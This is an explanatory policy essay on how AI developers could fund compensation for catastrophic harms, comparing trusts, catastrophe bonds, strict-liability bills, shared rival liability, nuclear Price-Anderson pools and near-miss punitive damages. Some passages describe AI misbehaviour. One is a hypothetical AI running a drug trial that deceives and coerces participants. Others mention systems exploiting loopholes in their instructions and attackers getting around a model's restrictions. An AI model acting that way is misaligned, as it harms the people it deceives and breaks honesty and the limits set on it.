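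A mutual would also reduce the cost of idle capital. If five developers each kept $2 billion in a trust, they would tie up $10 billion. If more than one large claim at a time were unlikely, a mutual could protect all five with $2 billion, or $400 million per member. But the saving depends on accidents happening separately. If the same attack worked against three members' models in one week, claims could reach $6 billion, and the mutual could pay only a third of that amount.

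Someone also has to provide the $2 billion at the start. Five premiums of $150 million raise $750 million a year, too little to cover a catastrophe in the first year. Trout and colleagues want an AI mutual to work with traditional insurers and reinsurers, but do not expect those companies to supply most of the money. The members would have to put in capital when they joined or agree to pay retrospective premiums.

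The premium would be trivial for some developers and crippling for others. A $200 million premium is less than 0.2 per cent of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the premium would equal 24 to 40 per cent of that revenue. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity if the law also applied to smaller companies, but argues that allowing pure captives would hurt small developers, because the largest companies would insure themselves and the rest would struggle to find cover.

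Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI developers. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards, as cyber insurers do when a customer does not use multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that even a crude price, based on the size of a developer's operations, would discourage it from doing too much too fast. Trout concedes a lot with this second reply, because a price based on size gives a developer a reason to do less but no reason to do the same work more safely, which was Trout's complaint about the nuclear fees.

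Trout also reviewed how insurers had priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. They priced a risk fairly well once they had recognised it, even with little data, but badly when they had not thought of it at all, as with terrorism before September 2001. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since insurers are already worried about it, but they could still overlook the kind of catastrophe that occurs.

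### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who studies AI liability, propose that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*), so he could gain from a market that needs such measurements.

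A developer would first set up a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity to hold the money. Investors would buy bonds from it, and it would put their money into safe assets that it could sell quickly. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. The payout trigger might be a court award or a measurable technical event, after which the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

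The coupon would have a base rate and a surcharge, and the surcharge would be lower for developers with better scores in a Catastrophic Risk Index. This index would be an independent safety rating, which someone would have to create. Reti and Weil expect it to draw on the work of organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

Their arithmetic starts from an estimate that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average, as if a catastrophe wiped out the bonds once every 50 years. Investors want much more than this in return, because the loss could come in the first year and because the 2 per cent could be wrong. Reti and Weil therefore multiply the expected loss by a "risk multiple" and add the result to the expected loss. Past catastrophe bonds suggest multiples of about 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood risks, and for AI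 they use 4 to 6. The coupon is then:

- 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% at the low end
- 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% at the high end

They next suppose that five large developers would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. The collateral would be about $350 million if that total is 14 per cent of it, or $500 million if it is 10 per cent.

The bonds would therefore cover at most half of a $1 billion catastrophe, and 0.5 per cent of a $100 billion one. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor. They think government mandates, more participants and growing investor confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same coupon rates, that much cover would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year.

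The bonds solve the problem of a fund that starts empty, because all the money is there from the first day. If the developers instead paid $50 million a year into a trust, they would need seven to ten years to save the same amount, ignoring interest.

The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent figure, which is not based on any loss record. The table keeps premiums at $50 million and the multiples at 4 to 6, and changes only the expected loss.

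| Expected loss per year | Coupon | Collateral that $50 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5–7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $143 million to $200 million |
| 10% | 50–70% | $71 million to $100 million |

For a fixed budget, then, the more likely investors think a catastrophe is, the less cover the developers get.

Whether bonds are cheaper than idle cash depends on the returns a developer gives up by holding the cash. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer that put $100 million into a trust would lose $8 million a year in returns. At a 2 per cent expected loss, it would also pay out an average of $2 million a year, for a total cost of $10 million. Bonds for the same amount would cost it $10 million to $14 million a year. For the startup whose investors expect 25 per cent, holding the cash would cost $23 million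 a year, so bonds would be much cheaper if investors offered it similar terms.

The index would also give developers only a weak incentive at this scale. If a developer pays about $10 million a year, a perfect safety score would save it at most that much. Reti and Weil note that frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The surcharge would matter more in a much larger market, or if a bad score also drove away customers.

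### Why investors might stay away

Investors have plenty of money for this sort of risk. Their holdings of catastrophe bonds and similar investments reached a record $136 billion in 2025, according to Aon figures in The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*. The $500 million for AI would be less than 0.4 per cent of that.

Investors have been much less keen on cyber risk, which is probably the closest existing comparison. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues, who attribute this to the cost of backing every dollar of cover with a dollar of collateral. An insurer that pools risks can promise far more than it holds. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported that, by early September 2026, no new cyber catastrophe bonds had been issued that year under Rule 144A,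 the usual route for selling such bonds to large investors in the United States.

Insurers are preparing catastrophe bonds for the AI industry, but these would mainly protect buildings. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* describes plans for bonds that would provide up to $1 billion of cover for a data centre or group of data centres, mostly against natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Investors have long experience of pricing these risks, wherever the building is and whatever it contains.

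An AI catastrophe would probably also hurt investors by lowering share prices. Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because disasters such as earthquakes rarely move the stock market. Suppose a pension fund has $10 million in AI catastrophe bonds and $100 million in shares. If a catastrophe wiped out the bonds and cut the shares' value by 20 per cent, the fund would lose $30 million at once. Many investors are in this position, because the top AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, according to an estimate that Trout and colleagues cite.

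Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem and suggest that investors could combine the bonds with bets against technology shares. That would work, but the bets lose money whenever the shares rise, so investors would want a higher coupon to pay for them. The victims' money would be safe in any case, because the vehicle holds safe assets.

The lack of information is harder to fix. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list conditions that make a risk insurable and argue for judging each new arrangement by which of these conditions it relaxes. A catastrophe bond helps when a loss is too large for insurers, because it brings in money from other investors, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely the loss is. The developer knows far more about its models than investors do, and a developer with worrying test results has the most to gain from selling bonds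 before anyone else sees those results.

Reti and Weil would require developers to disclose their risk measurements and submit to outside audits. They also argue that a failed bond sale would be useful because it would signal that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they could not understand the contract, and the failed sale alone would not show which explanation was correct. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before a bond can have a meaningful price.

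Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest getting some figures before any AI catastrophe by adapting an exercise the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and makes insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. A similar exercise for AI catastrophes would help investors judge how large a loss could be. But the coupon also depends on how likely the loss is, and the exercise would help much less in estimating that.

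Without such figures, a catastrophe bond market for AI may not develop until after harm has occurred. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that large AI incidents may prompt its creation. The bonds would then come too late to compensate the victims of those first incidents.

### Bonds whose terms the developer writes

A similar proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would also hold investors' money in escrow and pay it out after a harm. The bonds are meant for failures of today's systems more than for catastrophes, such as when a system exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps giving confident but false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would write its own payout trigger. The reasoning is that even developers can't foresee every way an AI system might misbehave, so any official list would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate the developer's safety practices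 and its trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

The proposal includes a simple mathematical model of that return. An investor can put $1 into a safe asset and get back *r*, or put it into the bond and get back *R*, or nothing if the trigger is met. If *p* is the chance that the trigger is met and *a* measures how much the investor dislikes risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

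(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

For example, if the safe return is 4 per cent (*r* = 1.04) and *a* is 1, a bond with a 2 per cent chance of a payout has to return about 7.8 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, it has to return about 14.1 per cent. If the chance is above roughly 35 per cent, the investor won't buy the bond at any return. A developer that makes its system safer therefore pays less. It usually also pays less if it discloses more, because investors then see less chance of a very bad outcome.

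But the model also shows a problem with letting developers write the trigger. Investors lose money only when the trigger is met, so a narrow trigger makes the bond safer for them and they should accept a lower return. The proposal assumes instead that they will demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. A developer could sell $500 million of bonds that pay out only if its chatbot fails in one very unlikely way, pay investors little more than the safe rate of interest, and announce that it had set aside $500 million for victims.

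The developer and the investors would both be happy with that deal, but the victims would have no say in it. Someone acting for the victims, most likely a regulator, would have to write or at least approve the trigger. The same applies to the bonds proposed by Reti and Weil. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of cover as a condition of their licence, but this would offer little protection unless the regulator also controlled what the bonds paid out for.

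## The case for collecting the money after a harm

If developers pay only after a catastrophe, they pay nothing in the years without one. They can use the money in the meantime, and they avoid the lost returns and the tax cost of saving early.

If the money is collected after a catastrophe, nobody has to guess the size of the bill in advance, because a court can count the dead, the injured and the ruined property. The price of a catastrophe bond depends heavily on such guesses. If the law makes other developers share the bill, each of them also has a reason to watch its rivals.

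### Liability without a fund

The simplest version makes developers liable and leaves them to find the money. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill of this kind, which the nonprofit published in July 2026 for US states to adopt. It treats a harm as catastrophic if an AI model causes any of these:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
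- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or over 12 months across all of a developer's models, and it counts property damage over 12 months. It therefore covers harms that build up slowly, which California's "single incident" wording seems to leave out. For example, a developer whose chatbot caused ten deaths a month through bad medical advice would become liable in the tenth month. The infrastructure condition has no dollar figure, so a disruption that cost much less than $1 billion could also count.

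Liability under the bill is strict, so victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. It also cannot use a contract to make its customers pay.

Liability is also joint, so victims can collect the full amount from any frontier developer that helped make the model. Suppose developer A trains a model, developer B modifies it, and it causes $50 billion of damage. A has $200 billion and B has $2 billion. The victims can collect the full $50 billion from A. If a court then finds B 70 per cent responsible, A can claim $35 billion from B, but will get $2 billion at most. A therefore has a strong reason to be careful about who modifies its models.

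Only companies that contributed to the model can owe money under the bill, so rivals and passive investors owe nothing. A startup that modified A's model would owe nothing unless it, or a company that controlled it, had also done a training run above the bill's compute threshold.

The bill does not require a developer to buy insurance, post a bond or set money aside. This omission is surprising because *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, warns that one failure could do more damage than any insurer can absorb. Strict liability would give a rich developer a good reason to take care, but it would not help victims collect from a developer that lacks the money to pay damages, even if they won easily in court.

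The bill's rule on open-weight models, which anyone can download, has the same gap. For five years after releasing such a model, a developer stays liable for any catastrophic harm it could reasonably have foreseen. If the developer closes during those five years, the victims of a later attack have no company left to sue.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan calls for public bodies or neutral experts who can investigate models before they do harm.

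### Making rivals pay the rest

Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer cannot pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, all the other frontier developers should cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $20 billion. If the four other developers have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would pay $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion of the remaining $80 billion.

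Friedman, a law student when he wrote this, expects the threat of such bills to change how developers treat each other's safety. At present, a developer that builds a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models has little reason to give it away, and would struggle to sell it because rivals could copy it. But if the tool would cut a rival's yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, and the developer's share of the excess would be $16 billion, giving the tool away would save the developer an average of $80 million a year.

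Developers might also agree on common safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements, but suggests that the law creating the scheme could include an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt.

The scheme works only if courts find developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make it easier to hold them liable, so the two proposals fit together well. Private insurance could cover the first losses, and the rivals would then start paying at a higher level of damage.

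The formula for riskiness is a weaker part of the plan. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. All three mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share. Trout found the same fault in the old nuclear fees. Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but the formula would need some measure of safety, such as audit results, to do that.

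Developers would also find it hard to monitor their rivals, because they keep their models and test results secret from each other. A developer that discovered a dangerous practice at a rival could not stop it unless the two had already signed an agreement. The incentive to try is also reduced, because a developer that would owe 20 per cent of the excess gets only 20 per cent of the industry's saving when it makes a rival safer, but bears the whole cost of the effort.

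### How insurance guaranty funds work

Friedman modelled the scheme on the guaranty funds that protect Americans when their insurer fails. All 50 states have an arrangement of this kind. The National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds' *Supporting the Insurance Promise, Protecting Policyholders* (2023) describes the usual steps for property and casualty insurers:

1. A state court finds that an insurer is insolvent and orders its liquidation.
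2. The official in charge of the failed insurer passes its claim files to the guaranty fund.
3. The fund pays claims up to a legal limit, typically $300,000 each, using the failed insurer's remaining assets and any deposits it had made with the state.
4. If it needs more, the fund charges the healthy insurers in the state, typically up to 2 per cent of their premiums each year.

The system has a good record. Since the early 1970s it has handled more than 600 insurer failures and paid out more than $35 billion. Before it existed, a typical claimant could wait years and still receive only a fraction of what the insurer owed, according to *Guaranty Associations and Funds* (2025) by NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

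But much of the money comes from reserves that the insurer built up before it failed. Its assets can cover about 60 per cent of customers' claims, largely because regulators make insurers hold money against the policies they sell. Between 2000 and 2005, the busiest period for failures, the funds paid out $10 billion, half of which came from the failed companies' own assets and deposits. No rule makes AI developers hold similar reserves, so if one failed, its rivals could have to pay a much larger share of the claims.

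The yearly limits would also be far too low. If the remaining frontier developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a charge of 2 per cent would raise $4 billion a year, and they would need 20 years to cover an excess of $80 billion.

Guaranty funds are not an obvious model for making rivals watch each other either. Most have no role in checking whether insurers are solvent, which is state regulators' job. Insurers can also recover much of what they pay, and one that gets its money back has little reason to worry about a reckless competitor. Some states let insurers add a surcharge to customers' bills or raise their prices, according to a 2025 survey of state laws by the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds. Alabama lets them subtract what they paid the fund from their premium taxes over five years, so the state's taxpayers end up paying.

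A few funds collect money before an insurer fails. New York's fund charges insurers whenever its balance falls below $150 million, and Pennsylvania's workers' compensation fund does the same below $500 million.

### When the rivals start paying

Friedman considers four loss triggers for the rivals' payments. Under an exhaustion trigger, the rivals pay only once the developer at fault has nothing left, as with guaranty funds. Under the other three, they start paying when the damage passes a fixed sum, when it passes a set share of what that developer could pay, or when a public authority decides they should.

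The choice can move tens of billions of dollars from one company to another. The table assumes that the developer at fault could pay at most $100 billion.

| Trigger | Rivals pay if damage is $60 billion | Rivals pay if damage is $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Nothing | $50 billion |
| Fixed sum of $10 billion | $50 billion | $140 billion |
| Half of what the developer could pay | $10 billion | $100 billion |
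| Authority's decision | Whatever it decides | Whatever it decides |

Of these triggers, exhaustion of the developer's assets gives developers the most reason to be careful, because the developer at fault loses everything before anyone else pays. A fixed trigger of $10 billion creates serious moral hazard, because a developer with $100 billion would bear only a tenth of what it could afford and might be less careful than under ordinary liability.

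Friedman nevertheless doubts that exhaustion is right for AI. The developer at fault might be close to a safety breakthrough, or be the company best placed to prevent the next disaster. If it collapsed, its staff and technology could go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He suggests that keeping such a developer in business may sometimes be better, perhaps by making exhaustion the default and allowing exceptions.

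This argument is weaker than it looks, because a bankrupt company does not have to close. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court reorganises its debts, and its creditors can end up owning it. The shareholders could lose everything while the safety researchers kept working there, although some would probably leave. An exception would also be hard to keep narrow, since almost any frontier developer could say its research was vital.

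If rivals pay early, Friedman suggests treating the money as a loan that the developer at fault must repay over time. The government could also cut off the developer's access to grants and legal safe harbours. A loan reduces moral hazard if the developer survives to repay it.

Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists. When a developer today can't pay all the damages it owes, the victims bear the rest, and they can do nothing about its behaviour beforehand. Under his scheme the unpaid damages fall on rival developers, who understand the technology and have a reason to complain.

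### What the nuclear industry has promised

The United States has had a large scheme for collecting money after a nuclear accident since 1975, when Congress added retrospective premiums to the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the act in 1957 because utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance and a limit on what they could owe. Payments to the public come in layers. The table uses figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

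| Layer | Amount | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | Insurers, from premiums that operators pay every year |
| Retrospective premium | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | All operators, after an accident that costs more than $500 million |
| Surcharge | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total | All operators, if the first two layers may not be enough |
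| Anything above about $16.3 billion | No set amount | Congress decides |

The first layer is cheap, with an average annual premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. Trout finds that the insurers make a real effort to price each site's risk, but they never bear more than the policy limit, which protects them from a catastrophic loss.

The operators' total liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. In return, they must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary for full and prompt compensation. The law does not specify a source for this money, though Congress could tax the operators again.

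Because of the limit, the company at fault would pay much less under Price-Anderson than under an exhaustion trigger. If an operator with one reactor caused $10 billion of damage to the public, it would lose its plant and pay a retrospective premium of at most $158 million, the same premium as every other operator with one reactor. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident.

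The limit also brings back some of the guesswork that collecting afterwards is supposed to avoid, because someone had to choose the maximum premium before any accident. An AI scheme could have no maximum, as in Friedman's outline, but then a $1 trillion catastrophe could bankrupt every developer in the pool.

The largest set of claims so far came from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available in the first layer. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the families returned several thousand dollars unspent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. In total, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

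All of this money came from insurance that operators had bought in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, public damages from an accident have never exceeded the first layer of insurance, so no operator has had to pay a retrospective premium. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that prepaid insurance can help victims quickly, but it didn't test how well operators would pay after an accident.

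### A handful of payers

The nuclear scheme spreads its cost over 95 reactors. If five AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion in equal shares, each would owe $3 billion. For a $100 billion catastrophe, each would owe $20 billion, or $25 billion if the one at fault could not pay. Anthropic could pay $25 billion from its recent holdings and share sales, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would owe 50 years of revenue.

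Unequal shares would spare the small developers, but the pool would then depend on one or two large ones. Suppose shares are proportional to revenue and the largest developer earns half of the total. If that developer causes the catastrophe and goes bankrupt, the pool loses its largest payer when the excess is greatest, and each remaining developer's share doubles.

Payers can also leave the pool. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) put the nuclear pool at 102 reactors, seven more than it has now. Each departure matters little in a pool of that size, and the premium has risen with inflation. If one of five AI developers merged with another or stopped training frontier models, the pool would lose a fifth of its members. Under an American scheme, it would also be hard to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country, even if its model were widely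 used there.

The providers that survive a catastrophe may be in financial trouble too. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of AI deployments. An attack that works on one provider's model may work on another's, so two of the three could face claims at once. Even if only one model failed, customers might stop trusting the rest, and a government might halt all frontier training. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, all of Japan's reactors were offline for a time, including those the tsunami had not touched.

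Suppose four surviving developers have each promised $20 billion. Each has $30 billion in cash, expects $50 billion in revenue over the next year, and has to pay $50 billion for staff and computing. In a normal year each could keep its promise. If a catastrophe halved their revenue, each would have only $5 billion left after paying its bills, so together they could pay only $20 billion of the $80 billion they promised.

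Fukushima also shows that several accidents can happen at once. Three reactors released radiation, and the damage to the public has passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar event in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a premium for each of the three accidents. The premiums would total almost $500 million for every reactor an operator owned.

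### How long victims would wait

Operators can spread the premium over several years, because *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor per accident in any one year. The full pool can therefore raise only about $2.3 billion a year and would take more than six years to collect the $15 billion.

Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, if the yearly limit on nuclear operators' premiums leaves too little for valid claims, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ask Congress for the money or, if Congress has approved it, borrow from the Treasury. The operators' later premiums then repay the advance with interest. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement so that victims receive money quickly while developers pay over several years. It would work only if Congress agreed to lend, and taxpayers would bear the loss if developers failed before repaying the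 money.

Legal disputes could take longer than the payments. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, although everyone knew from the first day which reactor was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) classifies nuclear accidents as relatively simple risks with long-lasting effects, and attacks on critical infrastructure as complex risks. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, investigators might need months to find out which model or models the attackers had used. Victims and developers in different countries would also have to settle whose courts and laws applied.

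An exhaustion trigger adds another delay, because rivals owe nothing until the developer at fault has run out of money, and a large bankruptcy can take years. A government could shorten the delay by making rivals advance the money as soon as damage passes a set amount and letting them recover it from the bankrupt company later.

### The pressure to forgive the debt

The companies that owe the charge will probably ask for relief when it falls due, and nuclear law already allows some. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-408* (1988) lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lower a year's premium if more than one accident happens in that year, or if the full amount would cause undue hardship to a company with several reactors or to its customers. The company must still pay the difference later, with interest.

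AI developers would have stronger arguments than the utilities against the charge. They could warn that it would take money from safety research or let a foreign rival overtake them. Friedman gives much the same reasons why a developer that has caused a catastrophe should perhaps survive, and developers that had done nothing wrong would be more justified in using them.

Developers have also begun lobbying over liability before any catastrophe. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would restrict when people can sue developers over harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would be protected only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Such a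 law would also weaken a retrospective charge, since rivals cover only what a court says the developer at fault owes.

A government would have even more trouble if it created the charge only after a catastrophe. In 1998 the Supreme Court blocked a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after the company had left the coal business. Developers that had never agreed to pay for a rival's accident could bring a similar challenge. A retrospective premium is less open to such a challenge because each company accepts it in advance, as a condition of its licence.

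Price-Anderson also has some protection against companies that refuse to pay. Operators must show every year that they could pay the premium, using a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities in escrow or proof of sufficient cash. If an operator defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim over its property and eventually revoke its licence. Revocation is a less convincing threat for AI if hospitals and banks depend on the developer's models.

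A letter of credit would be harder to escape, because a bank promises to pay if the developer does not. If the bank charged 1 per cent a year, a $20 billion letter would cost the developer $200 million a year, compared with $1.6 billion in lost returns on the same sum in a trust, under the assumptions used earlier. But banks would be reluctant to promise $20 billion for a company that might have just lost half its revenue. They would probably demand collateral, which would force the developer to leave money idle.

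## The case for tying reserves to danger thresholds and near misses

A reserve funded in advance ties up money for models that may turn out to be harmless, while a charge collected after a catastrophe depends on companies that may no longer be able to pay. A danger trigger is a compromise in which the developer keeps its money until there is evidence of danger, and must then fund a reserve before any catastrophe happens.

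Suppose a government wants a developer to hold $10 billion in trust. If each $1 billion loses $80 million a year in returns, as assumed earlier, the trust costs $800 million a year. If the developer won't build a dangerous model for another three years, waiting until then saves $2.4 billion. A startup that never builds one saves the whole cost. But the evidence of danger has to come early enough for the developer to raise the money, and while investors are still willing to provide it.

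That evidence could be a test result, the computing power behind a model, or a near miss (an incident that did little damage but might have done far more).

### If-then commitments

AI companies already use danger triggers for safety measures. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay training or release if they are not. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives an example in which the capability, which it calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get that advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

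In the ideal test, novices would try to build the weapon with the model's help. Nobody should run that experiment, so testers could instead give them similar laboratory tasks with a safer germ or, more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous. The primer therefore allows for a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest a model is nearing the tripwire.

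People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment if it takes effect only at a set trigger, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. A duty to fund a reserve once the trigger is met could appeal to both in the same way.

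By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this kind, and developers are still proposing new ones. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they understood and could monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

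### Adding money to the commitment

No one appears to have drafted a rule that makes a developer fund a reserve when a model crosses a danger threshold. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, crossing the tripwire leads to safeguards or a pause. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal rules that include outside testing and a power to ban the release of dangerous models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Also that month, a panel advising California's governor recommended audits and emergency shutdowns. The one new charge it suggested, a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, would go to a public computing project rather than a reserve, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

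A funding duty would be easy to add on paper. Suppose an approved laboratory gives 100 novices harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. Ten succeed using only a search engine. The tripwire is 50 successes with the model's help, and the buffer below it starts at 30. A developer whose new model reaches 30 would have to put $5 billion into a ring-fenced fund before releasing it. At 50, the developer would also need the safeguards, and the required sum might rise to $20 billion.

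The fund would compensate victims if safeguards that worked at release fail later, when someone steals the model or finds a new way around its restrictions. A developer should still not release a model whose safeguards don't work, so the law would have to require both the safeguards and the money. Otherwise a rich developer might treat the $20 billion as the price of permission to release a dangerous model.

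### Insurance that grows with a model's capabilities

Gabriel Weil, who later proposed catastrophe bonds with Daniel Reti, comes closest to proposing a funding rule of this kind. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to carry that much liability insurance. The developer could then deploy the model if it found coverage it could afford. Weil has also suggested requiring insurance for training, based on the capabilities the developer expects the model to have.

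The regulator would judge how bad a catastrophe could be, and the insurer would judge how likely it was. Weil trusts this arrangement more than a simple yes or no from a licensing agency. He also wants a more cautious party involved because some AI company leaders do not believe AI could cause a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit would not worry them much, but they would still have to persuade an insurer.

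Enough insurance is hard to find. Weil believed that policies of any kind top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, this would pay for 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's cover is only $300 million. If a regulator required $10 billion for a new model and insurers offered $300 million, the rule would effectively ban the model.

The regulator could let the developer put the other $9.7 billion into a trust. The developer would then have a trigger-based reserve, which would cost it $776 million a year in lost returns. But the insurer would have only 3 per cent of the total at stake, so it would have much less reason to inspect the developer carefully.

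### Damages for a near miss

Weil's other idea is to use punitive damages to charge a developer for a catastrophe that could have happened but did not. It is meant for harms too large for anyone to insure or compensate. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which repay what a victim has lost, and in some cases add punitive damages.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and perhaps a few hundred suffer health problems and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a system willing to do this might have done something much worse.

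The extra damages would depend on how much of this uncompensated risk the developer took when it deployed the system, and on how much trying to prevent the smaller harm would have reduced the larger risk. A system that deceives people to reach its goal would probably lead to high damages, while one that misreads a dosage table would not.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is:

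$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion

No court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. But suppose the same release has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a near miss that a court could deal with. To make the developer pay $1 billion on average, the court would have to charge this much in the near-miss case:

$1 billion ÷ 1/100 = $100 billion

Few developers could pay that. In the table, the expected harm stays at $1 billion while the chance of a near miss varies. The last column is for a developer that can pay at most $20 billion.

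| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed | What the developer pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $20 million |

Near-miss damages therefore work well when near misses are common, but when they are rare, the developer is again judgment-proof. Insurance would not easily solve this, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. The law could require the developer to keep $100 billion in a trust for such awards, but that would bring back the cost of idle money on a huge scale.

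Under ordinary rules, the few hundred people in the clinical trial might share an award of $100 billion. A legislature could instead send most of it to a fund for the victims of a later catastrophe, so that the near miss would trigger the creation of a reserve. Indiana already sends 75 per cent of punitive awards to a fund for victims of violent crime.

### Trout's objections and Weil's own doubts

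Trout has four objections to near-miss damages. The first is that courts have never used punitive damages this way, and that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil largely accepts this. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be acceptable. If the people in the clinical trial suffered $50 million of harm, an award of $100 billion would be 2,000 times as much. Weil does not expect courts to change these rules on their own. He thinks legislation has a better chance, partly because it would warn developers in advance.

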